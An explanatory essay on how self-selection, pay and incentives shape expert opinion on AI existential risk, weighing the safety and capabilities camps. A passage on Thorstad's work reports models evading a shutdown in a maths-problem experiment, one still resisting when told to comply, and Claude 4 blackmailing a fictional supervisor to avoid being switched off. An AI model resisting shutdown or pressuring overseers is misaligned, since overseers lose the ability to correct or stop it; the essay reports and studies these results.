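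The forecasters worried most about sensible people with relevant knowledge who "bounce off" the subject: neuroscientists who doubt that larger networks will be enough, engineers who find progress slow, and policy specialists who expect things to turn out safe by default. If asked for their reasons, these people would probably give poor ones that a safety researcher could answer on the spot. If they worked on their reasons for several years, they might give much better ones. The forecasters also discussed Thomas Aquinas's five proofs of God. One forecaster needed some time to understand what the proofs claimed, and then more work to see why they fail. A reader who gave up before that point would have had no good reply, even though the proofs are bad.

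The comparison doesn't show that the safety camp is wrong, and the forecaster who made it said so. Defenders of evolution once built similar libraries of answers to creationists, and they were right. He rejected the inference from "my side wins whenever I look at the arguments" to "my side is correct". He thought a better test was whether people move towards one side as they become better informed. Trammell's filter affects that test too, because the people who become well informed are partly those the first arguments persuaded. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Sempere that people in the safety camp are much more inclined than apologists to look for flaws in their own arguments.

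Every field selects its members, but the comment *In group “consensus” could just be selection effects* suggests that selection is more dangerous in AI safety because the arguments for AI risk are largely qualitative. Hardly anyone becomes a volcanologist without thinking that volcanoes matter, and nobody discounts volcanologists for it. If volcanologists agree on something false, an eruption can expose the mistake. A shared mistake about what a superintelligent machine would want could last much longer, because no such machine exists to test it on.

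Sempere also worried about the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI companies and safety organisations are based. People who move there often come to think the risk is higher. He suspected that influential people there treat high estimates as the rational ones, which rewards newcomers for agreeing. He had helped to run a rationality camp for young people, and was uneasy about how receptive people became to strange ideas, right or wrong, when away from their normal lives. This would be influence rather than self-selection, and an outsider who suspects both should discount the consensus for each.

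More recent accounts describe conditions in which such pressure could work. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, funders and researchers live and work in a handful of buildings in a few cities, and many are close friends or partners. One funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into the area since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary academic venues, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) traces how the field's ideas spread through careers advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment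 Research* (2026) draws on that study to warn about intellectual monoculture in a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation. These accounts make Sempere's suspicion more plausible, but they don't confirm it, because none of them measures how far anyone's opinion moved after joining.

Sempere still regarded existential risk from AI as important. He gave about a 40% chance that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build advanced AI systems that seek power, and about a 10% chance of doom. He doubted that the gap between his figures and higher ones mattered much in practice. Citing him for the view that selection effects make the danger negligible would misread him.

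He also acknowledged the essay's weaknesses. He noted that writing down a gut feeling can turn into rationalising it, and that much of the essay was a reaction to his own "imperfectly digested" understanding of a worldview from 2016 to 2019 that perhaps nobody still held. He wondered whether he had talked himself into a position that no direct argument could change. That is a danger of this line of thought, because someone who attributes every good argument to the number of people working on it can never learn from one. He expected the essay to suffer from the imbalance it described, since he had spent a few days on it and the safety community could easily spend weeks on a rebuttal.

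His colleagues' forecasts point the same way as his own. In Samotsvety (2022), eleven members together gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. The five who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before they joined the group gave 14%. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many safety researchers come from it. The five put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 slightly higher than the whole group did, at 86% against 81%, so they were not simply more doubtful about AI progress.

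Self-selection predicts a gap in this direction, though with five people it could easily be chance. The 14% is harder for a sceptic to explain away. Most of Samotsvety's forecasters had good records on other questions, and most had read or skimmed Carlsmith's long report, which the group discussed section by section over several weeks. Their forecast therefore comes closer than the public poll to Trammell's imagined experiment, in which people hear the whole case whether or not the beginning appeals to them. But the group had recruited some members through social connections, so it was not a random sample either.

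### Whether the critics are still missing

Trammell's filter and the pressure in the Bay Area are reasons to discount testimony, whereas Sempere's missing community affects the stock of arguments.

Counterarguments can make a large difference to readers' estimates of the danger from AI. The first round of the AI Impacts poll listed counterarguments beneath each argument for risk. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate of the danger, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates went up overall. The samples were small and the rounds differed in other ways, but a short list of objections seems to have been enough to change whether estimates rose or fell.

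Poor criticism doesn't fill the gap, and people in the safety camp disagree about what it shows. One LessWrong user, replying to *But have they engaged with the arguments*, said that reading the critics over four years had made him more worried, because they didn't seem to understand the main points. But according to a comment on *The main way I've seen people turn ideologically crazy*, any new idea attracts bad criticism by default, whatever its quality. If that is right, bad criticism is about equally likely whether or not the arguments for AI risk are sound, so it shouldn't change anyone's view. It may still cause believers to miss a good critic, because they learn from experience that most critics are not worth reading.

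In 2022 there was little serious criticism to read. *List of sources arguing against existential risk from AI* (Grace, 2022) had five entries. Two were a talk and an interview, both by Ben Garfinkel, who according to the Samotsvety discussion still thought AI was a very big deal. Another was a debate in which one of the two debaters was Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known advocate of the case for danger. Grace marked the list as incomplete, but it contained no journal articles. Some people tried to collect the missing objections directly. For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, the interviewer sought out effective altruists who doubted that AI could plausibly cause extinction or who thought the movement overrated the problem, aiming to understand rather than debate them. Such interviews can't capture the objections these doubters would have developed after a few years of work.

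Rigorous sceptical work was still scarce in 2025. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found plenty of scepticism in newspapers and on social media but hardly any scholarly work that developed it rigorously, so they had to reconstruct the premises of three popular arguments themselves. One is the Distraction Argument, which holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now, partly by feeding hype and investment. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. Even if the argument were sound, it would show only that people talk about extinction too much, not that extinction is unlikely. Even this account of the sceptics' case came partly from the safety camp, since Risto Uuk, who co-wrote it, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about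 existential risk.

David Thorstad's recent papers come much closer to what the forecasters thought was missing. In his work on power-seeking, he distinguishes claims that are easily confused. Power would help an agent achieve many different goals, but it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, still less that it will pursue enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone who argues that AI systems will seek catastrophic amounts of power therefore has to show that those systems will care too little about everything else. Thorstad examines the leading informal argument and a leading mathematical one and concludes that neither shows this.

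Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also addresses experimental evidence. In one experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When instructed to comply, two of those three resisted 2% of the time or less, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, but he denies that we can learn much from a maths exercise about what they would do when a catastrophe was at stake.

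His case has weak points. To show that language models understand what people want, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused. But a model's answer to a question is poor evidence of what it would do as an agent, and in his own shutdown paper he describes a test in which Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor who planned to switch it off. He also argues mainly that the case for danger is unproven, and an unproven danger can still be real. An outsider who finds him persuasive should move away from very high estimates of the danger, but he gives her little reason to lower her estimate to zero.

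Thorstad is no longer the only person developing the case against. He cites work by Dmitri Gallow, Nathaniel Sharadin and others against the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power or self-preservation, and *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* lists several more papers that question an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Even so, far more people have probably worked on the case for. If the critics in the earlier example had found six good considerations instead of three, a reader would see nine against six, and she would still have to allow for the difference.

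AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as biased decisions, are numerous enough to produce a large literature criticizing the safety camp's claims about extinction. Many of them think the talk of extinction is a distraction, but they mostly write about present harms instead. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 2,874 purely on safety and 2,959 purely on AI ethics. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one group or the other.

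## The case for discounting the capabilities camp as much or more

The people who build AI systems chose their jobs, just as safety researchers did, and someone who expects a technology to kill everyone is unlikely to spend her career making it more powerful. So an outsider who discounts safety researchers' agreement, on the grounds that they believed in the danger before they took the job, has a similar reason to discount engineers' calm. Some people think the engineers deserve the larger discount, because many of them have never looked at the arguments and would lose a lot of money if the industry slowed down.

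### Who agrees to build

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* (Kovarik, 2025) explains how a company can fill itself with people who sincerely underestimate a danger. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of destroying the world, and five job candidates put the chance at 2%, 4%, 10%, 14% and 20%. Their average is 10%, which is correct. If the company hires only the candidates who put the risk below 5%, its staff's average will be 3%. None of them has lied or taken a bribe, but anyone who asks them about the risk will get an answer that is far too low.

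This can happen without any manager intending it. Interviewers may prefer candidates who fit the company's culture, and worried people may not apply at all. Kovarik presents the mechanism as plausible but doesn't claim to know how strong it is in real companies.

An OpenAI employee commenting on the essay as leogao called selective hiring "very real". Leogao said that lots of people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company, and that the vast majority of its staff don't take the possibility seriously. This is one employee's guess, and later press reports of fear among staff at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that opinion has shifted or was never so uniform.

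Safety advocates may strengthen this filter themselves. One forum commenter objected to their habit of urging worried people to stay out of capabilities research, which everyone else calls AI research. If worried people follow the advice, AI researchers will end up agreeing that the risk is not a real problem, and outsiders will hear that the experts are not worried.

The filter seems to be weak across the industry. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Researchers in industry and in universities gave the same median estimate, 5%, of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. If fear kept many researchers out of industry, the industry figure should be lower. But "industry" here includes any company that employs researchers, and the filter could still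 be strong at the few companies that build the most capable models.

Some people join AI companies because they are worried about AI. Carlsmith, whose six-premise argument for catastrophe Thorstad criticises, left the funder Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He said he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the median person at Anthropic. He thought that leading AI companies were unusually well placed to do some useful things, such as sharing credible evidence of danger, and that the world was probably better off with Anthropic than without it.

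Carlsmith's new job is mainly safety work, but people who build models can reason the same way. A commenter on Kovarik's essay noted that employees often expect their company to use its power better than whichever company would replace it, and found it worrying that people at so many companies believe this. They can't all be right, but anyone who believes it can think AI is very dangerous and still build it.

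### The unilateralist's curse

Selection also affects which projects exist for people to join. When any one of several groups can start a project, the group that judges it most favourably is most likely to start it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that groups acting on their own judgement will then start too many harmful projects, even if every group wants only the common good. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

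For example, suppose five groups could each build an AI system that would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. They estimate its value at −2.1, −1.6, −1.0, −0.5 and +0.2. The average estimate is right, and four of the groups decide against building, but the fifth goes ahead. A reporter who visits the people building the system will find that they all think it is worthwhile, and may never meet the four groups that decided against it.

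In the paper's model, each group's estimate is the true value plus an independent random error that averages zero. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, each group has about a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking the project worthwhile. The chance that at least one of *N* groups makes this mistake is

1 − 0.84ᴺ.

This comes to about 50% for four groups, 58% for five and over 80% for ten.

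The paper is about decisions, but the same process skews testimony. With five groups, the highest estimate is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true value, and with ten it is 1.54. An outsider who knows that a company's founders were the most optimistic of several groups should therefore adjust their estimate downwards, even if she trusts their honesty and competence. The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because nobody else thought the item was worth that price.

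Bostrom and colleagues give a possible example from atomic physics. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the American-led Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Jacob Coxon described similar reasoning at AI companies about competitors.

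Founders who know about the curse can correct for it themselves, just as experienced bidders offer less than they think an item is worth. In one of the paper's examples, where the true values of projects vary around zero, two groups should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54. With four groups, the threshold rises to 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that agents who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the curse, though people often mistake it for a flaw in collective action that affects all agents. If founders have already lowered their estimates for this reason, an outsider who lowers them again will overcorrect.

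The model also depends on the assumption that a project has the same value whoever carries it out, which many people at AI companies would deny. Someone who thinks the first company in the race is reckless may start a second one out of fear. The curse therefore applies more to whoever starts a race than to those who join it later. Anthropic's founders, for instance, were not confident that AI would go well.

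*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support their warning. If people who acted alone have usually been right, majority opinion has tended to be too cautious, and the most favourable estimate may be closer to the truth than the average. Bostrom and colleagues exclude this possibility from their model by assuming that the groups' errors average zero.

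The curse works in reverse when any one party can block a project, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution. The most pessimistic party then decides the outcome. If any safety organisation could halt AI development alone, the one that did so would probably have overestimated the danger, and an outsider would have to correct for that. No safety organisation has this power, while several companies can build advanced AI, so for now the curse mainly skews the testimony of people who build AI.

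### Unexamined unconcern

An engineer who says that AI won't kill anyone may have considered the question carefully or never thought about it. Gates said in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that most of the researchers interviewed had not thought much about the world more than 50 years ahead or heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In the full set of 97 interviews from early 2022, 76% of the researchers had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Awareness has probably grown since ChatGPT came out later that year.

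The OpenAI employee leogao similarly wrote that most people at the company have no strong beliefs about where their work is leading, just as the average Amazon employee probably has no strong opinion about delivery drones. Another commenter called this insane, given that the heads of AI companies publicly warn of human extinction. Leogao replied that for most people "their job is just a job", and that they care about their pay, their colleagues and their families.

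An outsider can be badly misled by counting unexamined opinions as expert judgements. Suppose that 80 of 100 engineers have never considered whether AI could cause a catastrophe and say they are unconcerned. The other 20 have studied the question, and 12 are unconcerned while 8 are worried. A headcount gives 92 unconcerned to 8 worried. But the 80 would have said they were unconcerned whether or not AI is dangerous, so their answers have a likelihood ratio of 1 and she should ignore them. That leaves 12 to 8, a much weaker reason to be unconcerned.

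There is limited evidence that the 80 would become worried if they studied the question, as safety researchers sometimes assume. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, people who had thought a lot about the question gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues warn that the concern may have come first, since worried people have a reason to think about the topic. Even if thinking caused the whole difference, it is only four percentage points, and at least half of those who had thought a lot still put the risk below 10%.

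The survey also summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI gives you exactly what you ask for, not what you want. About 54% of respondents said this was a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Many builders may therefore accept part of the case for danger when someone explains it and still see no reason to change what they do. When Field gave AI experts a short passage to read, their opinions hardly changed, which suggests brief exposure to the arguments makes little difference.

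People can also have good reasons for not examining an argument. A physicist doesn't need to study the plans for a perpetual motion machine to know it won't work. One forum commenter claimed that many of the standard arguments for AI doom appeal only to people who lack a grounding in deep learning and neuroscience. If so, an engineer could be unconcerned because of her expertise, even if she has never read those arguments.

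An outsider can test this by asking her why she is unconcerned. The physicist can name the law the machine would break, and an engineer whose confidence comes from her expertise should be able to point to something about how AI systems work. The test is imperfect because experts sometimes have sound instincts they can't explain well. But if she answers that she has never really thought about it, her opinion is not an expert judgement.

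### What neither camp may assume

Each camp tends to attribute the other's opinion to ignorance. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. On the other side, Grace and colleagues asked 671 AI researchers how far people's concerns about future AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. About 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", though they may have had the general public in mind. Both camps can cite Field's survey, because the least worried experts knew least about safety concepts and the safety researchers knew slightly less about machine learning.

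A principle from the philosophy of disagreement limits how each camp can use such explanations. Christensen calls it Independence in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*. It requires you to set aside the reasoning behind your own belief when you assess how much someone's opposing belief should count. Otherwise anyone could dismiss any number of experts by saying that they must be wrong because they reject something true.

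In Christensen's main example, two friends who have been right equally often in the past split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. The first can discount her friend's answer on the grounds that her friend is tired or has drunk more wine, but not on the grounds that the correct answer is $43. Christensen also lets her stay confident if she has checked her sum repeatedly with a calculator, because she could have judged that method's reliability before she saw the bill.

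A safety researcher can therefore fairly discount an engineer's opinion because he has spent only an hour on the arguments for danger, but not on the grounds that the arguments are sound and he must have misunderstood them. He can fairly discount hers because she has never trained a large model, but not on the grounds that the danger is obviously imaginary. Either can point out that the other's colleagues selected themselves into their field, but must then apply the same reasoning to their own colleagues.

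Independence doesn't settle how far anyone should change their mind. Christensen considers a rule that you must move towards the other person's view unless you have independent reason to think you are better placed to judge. He rejects it because of cases like a man in a foil hat who says that most people are deluded and that Elvis told him so. The man disputes so many of your beliefs that you have almost no independent reason to think you are the better judge, so the rule would make you give up most of what you believe.

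Christensen prefers a rule under which you should move further toward another person's view when you have stronger independent reasons to think they match you in knowledge and reasoning. The more you disagree about, the less independent evidence you have about each other, so the less reason you have to compromise. The AI camps disagree about a lot besides the size of the risk. Field cites a distinction between an engineering approach, which reasons from existing AI systems, and a philosophical approach, which uses thought experiments about much more advanced ones. Someone who distrusts the other camp's whole method has less reason to compromise with it than the friends in the restaurant have with each other.

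This can leave both camps entitled to keep most of their confidence, as another of Christensen's examples helps show. Suppose 99% of almanacs are highly accurate and 1% are wrong about nearly everything. If your almanac and a stranger's disagree about one fact, you should doubt yours. If they disagree about 17 facts in a row, at least one of them is almost certainly bad, and if you have good reason to trust your publisher, you should conclude that the stranger's is the bad one. The stranger may have equally good reason to trust his publisher. An outsider with no special reason to trust either publisher can tell that at least one almanac is bad, but not which one.

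### Pay and status

Money and status are also separate reasons for distrust, and people in both camps cite them. In one study, experts gave higher estimates of AI risk than skilled forecasters did. A commenter in a forum dispute tried to explain the gap by saying that safety workers have a "giant financial and status incentive" to inflate the danger, and that people who overestimate the risk are more likely to become safety experts.

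Others replied that AI safety would be a very odd career choice for anyone who wanted to be rich and famous. One said that AI developers benefit from downplaying the danger, and that the same accusation would apply to experts on nuclear war or climate change. The first commenter answered that a safety worker's job and social standing depend entirely on the risk being high. Another participant thought status might be a motive but doubted that job security was much of one, since people with these skills can easily find other work.

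A high salary need not bias a person's opinion, because bias depends on how much she would lose by changing her mind or saying so. A safety researcher on a modest salary may lose her funding if she decides that the danger is small, while a well-paid engineer may lose nothing by becoming privately worried, as long as she keeps working and nobody slows the industry down.

*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* points out that AI companies pay nearly all their staff substantially in equity, including the people who decide whether new models are safe to release. A company's shares would probably fall if it stopped releasing models, so these people could lose huge sums by raising the alarm. The paper proposes paying them in cash instead.

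This incentive affects the companies' safety researchers as well as their builders. A safety researcher with company shares speaks against her financial interest when she says that the danger is serious, but a researcher who depends on worried donors does not. An outsider should therefore look at who pays each person, and how, rather than assume that everyone in a camp has the same incentive.

Carlsmith discussed these pressures before he started at Anthropic. He worried that he might come to depend on his salary, that equity would make him less willing to harm the company's commercial prospects, and that an echo chamber might change his views. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave. He also arranged that only writing about his own work there would need the company's approval, so that he could write freely about AI in general. He acknowledged that some risk of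 bias remained.

Money may motivate senior staff less than it seems to. According to leogao, quite a few no longer work for financial gain and instead want to achieve something great or help shape the future. Such ambitions could bias them too, since it is unpleasant to think that your greatest achievement might be a disaster. Leogao also said that safety projects get much more support if they improve a model's capabilities or prevent an embarrassing failure in a current product. Staff can respond by changing their projects without changing their beliefs.

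Concern for status can push estimates of AI risk down as well as up. One forum commenter compared several published estimates of around 3% with safety researchers' figures of around 30%. The commenter thought the lower figures protected the reputations of the people and organisations that gave them, while the higher ones came from people who had selected themselves for severe concern. Someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the most pessimistic safety organisations, doubted that pessimism had brought the institute more money, or its staff a better social life, than optimism would have.

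### Comparing the two camps

Which camp deserves the larger discount depends on several factors. The table gives a rough comparison, based partly on the evidence above and partly on how the two kinds of job differ.

| Factor | Safety camp | Capabilities camp | Suggests a larger discount for |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strongly belief drives entry | Strongly, since concern is the main reason to take the job | Weakly for most people, who may join for the work or the pay, but perhaps strongly for founders | Safety |
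| How many members have considered the question | Nearly all | Possibly a minority | Capabilities |
| Pay | Often modest, and may depend on donors who think the danger is real | Often high, with shares that would lose value if development stopped | Capabilities |
| Status | Colleagues may reward concern, while outsiders may mock it | Companies reward useful products, and colleagues may admire ambition | Unclear |
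| Cost of leaving | Friends and a sense of purpose, though other jobs may pay better | Salary and shares not yet received, though other jobs are easy to find | Unclear |
| Size | Small | Large | Safety |

An outsider can't just count the rows, because different rows call for different kinds of discount. If many engineers have never considered the question, she should give their opinions less weight. If safety researchers joined because they were already worried, she should adjust their average level of worry downwards, but she can still learn from a researcher whose level of worry differs from what she expected.

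How hard it is to leave a group affects both who stays and what they say, so its overall effect is difficult to assess. If leaving is easy, people who change their minds will go, and those who remain will agree with each other more. If it is hard, some of the doubters will stay and the group's real opinions will be more varied. But those doubters may keep quiet, in which case an outsider will hear the same agreement as if they had left.

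Group size matters because removing a small group with extreme views changes the average of everyone else only slightly. In the dispute about forecasters, someone replied that selection "cuts both ways", since forecasters who thought the risk was substantial might already have left to become safety researchers. Selection does affect both groups, but the effects can be very unequal. If the most worried 16% of a pool form one group, the formula for the average of a group selected by a cutoff puts them 1.53 standard deviations above the overall mean and the other 84% only 0.29 below it.

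The overall mean is zero on this scale, so 16% of 1.53 must equal 84% of 0.29, and both come to about 0.24. The larger group has about five times as many people, so its average is only about a fifth as far from the mean. Even without a bell curve, whenever a pool splits into two groups of different sizes, the smaller one's average is further from the overall mean, unless the two groups have the same average.

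The calculation measures how far each group is from average opinion, but not which group is closer to the truth. On the earlier 100-point scale of worry, with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, the worried group averages about 55 and everyone else about 37. If the right level of worry is 40, the worried group is off by 15 points and the others by 3. If the right level is 60, the worried group is off by 5 and the others by 23.

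The capabilities camp is only part of the other 84%, most of whom work on something else. If its members are a random sample of that 84%, they too will average 0.29 below the mean. If they are the least worried 16% of the pool, they will average 1.53 below it, and the two camps will need equally large corrections in opposite directions. If they are the least worried 5%, they will average 2.06 below it and need a larger correction than the safety camp, even though the safety camp consists entirely of the most worried people.

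Field's survey suggests that safety researchers are further from average opinion than people in industry are. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, and the overall average was 3.13. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, about 1.3 standard deviations below the overall average, while people in industry averaged 3.57, about 0.4 standard deviations above it. The sample had only about ten safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme, and the people in industry didn't necessarily work on the most capable models.

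Applying the same rule to both camps can therefore produce different discounts. The safety camp's average needs the larger correction if concern largely determines who joins it, while most builders choose their jobs for other reasons and hold views close to those of the wider pool. The capabilities camp's average needs the larger correction if the leading companies recruit from a small group of unusually unworried people, or if staff understate their worries to protect the value of their shares. Its opinions also deserve less weight if most of its members have never considered the question. To decide between these possibilities, an outsider would need to know what people in each camp believed before they joined, what fraction of the pool each camp took, how many members have examined the arguments, and what they would lose by changing their minds.

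## The case for weighing arguments instead of counting believers

Some people accept that self-selection shapes both camps but think it should hardly change an outsider's opinion, because people sort themselves by good arguments as well as bad ones. Biologists agree about evolution partly because people who reject it rarely become biologists, but this doesn't weaken the fossil evidence. They think an outsider should evaluate the arguments about AI rather than work out why each person believes them.

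### Biologists and evolution

About half of the American public rejects human evolution, according to *Conflict reducing practices in evolution education*, and in 2020 as many as 35% of students in introductory college biology did not think that life shares a common ancestry. Almost no scientists still doubt evolution. *Teaching nature of science in introductory biology* quotes the US National Academy of Sciences as stating that "there is no debate within the scientific community over whether evolution occurred".

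Students who doubt evolution leave biology or change their minds before they become professors. Teaching probably accounts for some of the change. In *Acceptance and knowledge of evolutionary theory among third-year university students in Spain*, biology students knew more about evolution than students of chemistry, history or English, and their knowledge depended partly on how much of their course covered it. But this finding is about knowledge, and students can learn a theory without coming to believe it.

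Two fields can be equally unanimous even if very different shares of the people who entered them have left. Even if every doubter in the American classes left and nobody changed their mind, at least 65% of the students who started would remain. In the earlier example of three rounds of arguments about AI, the believers who remained were only 16% of those who started.

The example shows that a self-selected group can be right, but not that its agreement is good evidence. If an outsider knew only that people who reject evolution don't become biologists, she would learn almost nothing from biologists' agreement, and her confidence should come from fossils, genes and predictions that could have failed. A forecaster quoted in Nuño Sempere's essay placed fields on a spectrum from evolutionary biology to Time Cube, a crank theory about the nature of time. The forecaster put AI risk in the range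 where selection is a significant consideration, but granted that people would have the same suspicion about a young scientific theory that later proved correct.

### When the arguer stops mattering

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Read the Sequences) explains why arguments might make headcounts unnecessary. In its example, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks, and a listener sensibly believes the geologist. Both then present full technical cases that are equally good, with references that check out. If the listener can follow the cases, the geologist now has at most a minor advantage.

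The reasoning depends on a chain of causes. When a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts come to believe it because of those arguments. Once the listener knows how good the arguments are, the experts' belief has nothing to add:

P(claim is true | arguments, experts' belief) = P(claim is true | arguments)

An outsider who fully understood the arguments for and against AI risk could ignore how many people believe in it and how those believers were selected, because neither would be further evidence.

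Yudkowsky concedes that in practice nobody can stop relying on authority completely. A good authority is more likely to know about any counterevidence, and hearing the evidence that a lesser authority considered doesn't tell a listener what that authority missed. Some steps in an argument also depend on intuitions that take decades to acquire. Sempere worried about missing counterevidence because he thought critics of the case for danger had put in far less work than its advocates.

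### Bensinger's reply

Rob Bensinger, who did research communications for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Sempere's essay in 2023. Sempere remarked that no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to argue that Bensinger was wrong.

Bensinger replied that a large number of arguments for AI risk is not in itself a sign of filtering, because people would also share many arguments if the arguments were correct. He is right, but the number of arguments may not be evidence of danger either. Suppose a large literature on the danger is 90% likely to appear whether or not the danger is real, because worried people write more. The size of the literature then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so an outsider shouldn't count it for or against the safety camp.

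Bensinger argued that to justify discounting an argument, a critic needs a model of how the people making it came to their view, not a count of what they published. He compared MIRI with the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group whose researchers had looked at many topics and concluded that some, such as biosecurity, were very important and that others, such as asteroids, were not. If they had judged differently, the institute would have carried on with different interests. MIRI started out trying to speed up AI and changed its mind. An outsider who accepts this account should discount MIRI's arguments less than those of an organisation that donors set up to spread alarm. She can't tell the two kinds of organisation apart by counting papers, because both would publish a lot of alarming ones.

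Bensinger also pointed to his own list of reasons to be less worried about AI. Another commenter thought that one post did little to balance everything else Bensinger and MIRI had written. Bensinger answered that an honest person who thinks the risk is extremely high should write mainly about what makes it high. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, from AI Impacts, which also studies the danger, restates the main argument for catastrophe and collects objections to it. Such lists are evidence against deliberate concealment, but they can't include objections that would occur only to someone with a very different background.

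According to Bensinger, selection usually means that a reader has to search a little longer for the other side's arguments, but it doesn't leave her helpless. He added that unequal effort matters less as a debate gets older. Even if ten times as much work goes into finding reasons to worry, the imbalance matters less by the thousandth argument than by the tenth.

Suppose, as a simple model, that each person-year of work uncovers 10% of the good arguments that the person's side has not yet found. After 100 person-years of work by advocates and 10 by critics, the advocates have found practically all of their arguments and the critics have found 65% of theirs (1 − 0.9¹⁰). When the totals reach 300 and 30, the critics have found 96%. The advocates have still done ten times as much work, but the reader now misses very few of the good arguments.

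The model assumes that a year of criticism is as productive as a year of advocacy, which Bensinger himself doubted. He thought people might have put more total effort into arguing against the danger, but that this effort was shallower, like the effort of winning an argument at the office or writing a popular editorial. More work of that kind may never uncover the difficult objections. Swoboda and colleagues found that rigorous sceptical work was still scarce in 2025, so a reader in 2023 could not have found the best case against the danger just by searching for a few more minutes.

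### Which selection effect matters most

Bensinger also described different groups' incentives. Academics had a reason to ignore AI risk, because papers about it were hard to publish in leading journals. Journalists could gain from both frightening stories and exciting ones. Effective altruists had reason to avoid the subject around 2010, when it sounded cranky. By 2023 their largest funders were very worried, so the comfortable position was a moderate probability of doom, high enough to take seriously but lower than MIRI's.

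Bensinger thought the most important selection effect was in machine learning, and that it favoured low estimates of AI risk. Machine learning researchers have financial and social reasons to say that their work is not dangerous. They far outnumber the people who work on existential risk, and they are the experts an intelligent outsider would most naturally defer to. He guessed that, on balance, selection led intellectuals to produce too many arguments against AI risk. He called selection a "nontrivial but minor factor" and thought people could evaluate the arguments on their own terms.

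These are a MIRI employee's guesses, and they aren't all consistent. Bensinger also thought that machine learning researchers had a motive to avoid the subject, and people who avoid a subject don't produce arguments about it. The scarcity of serious sceptical work fits the idea that researchers stayed silent better than the idea that they produced many biased counterarguments. His claim is more convincing about testimony, because an outsider who asks "AI experts" what they think will mostly reach machine learning researchers, many of whom may never have examined the question.

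### A discount that nothing could change

Bensinger warned critics against reasoning in a way that would never let them take a high estimate of the probability of doom seriously. If a researcher gives more arguments for doom than for hope, the critic assumes she has filtered out strong reasons for hope. If she gives equal numbers of each, he concludes that she can't really think doom is so likely.

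If a critic expects to lower his estimate of the risk whatever a researcher says, probability theory requires him to lower it before she speaks. His present estimate must equal the average of the estimates he might hold after hearing her, weighted by how likely he thinks each outcome is. Suppose he puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and thinks there is a 75% chance that she will present a one-sided case. If a one-sided case would lower his estimate to 18%, a balanced case must raise it to 26%, since 0.75 × 18 + 0.25 × 26 = 20.

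He could consistently stay at 20% in both cases, but then he has decided in advance that he can learn nothing from her. That may be reasonable if he hears only her conclusion, because everyone at her organisation was bound to agree with it. It is much harder to justify once she gives her reasons, which may be better or worse than he expected.

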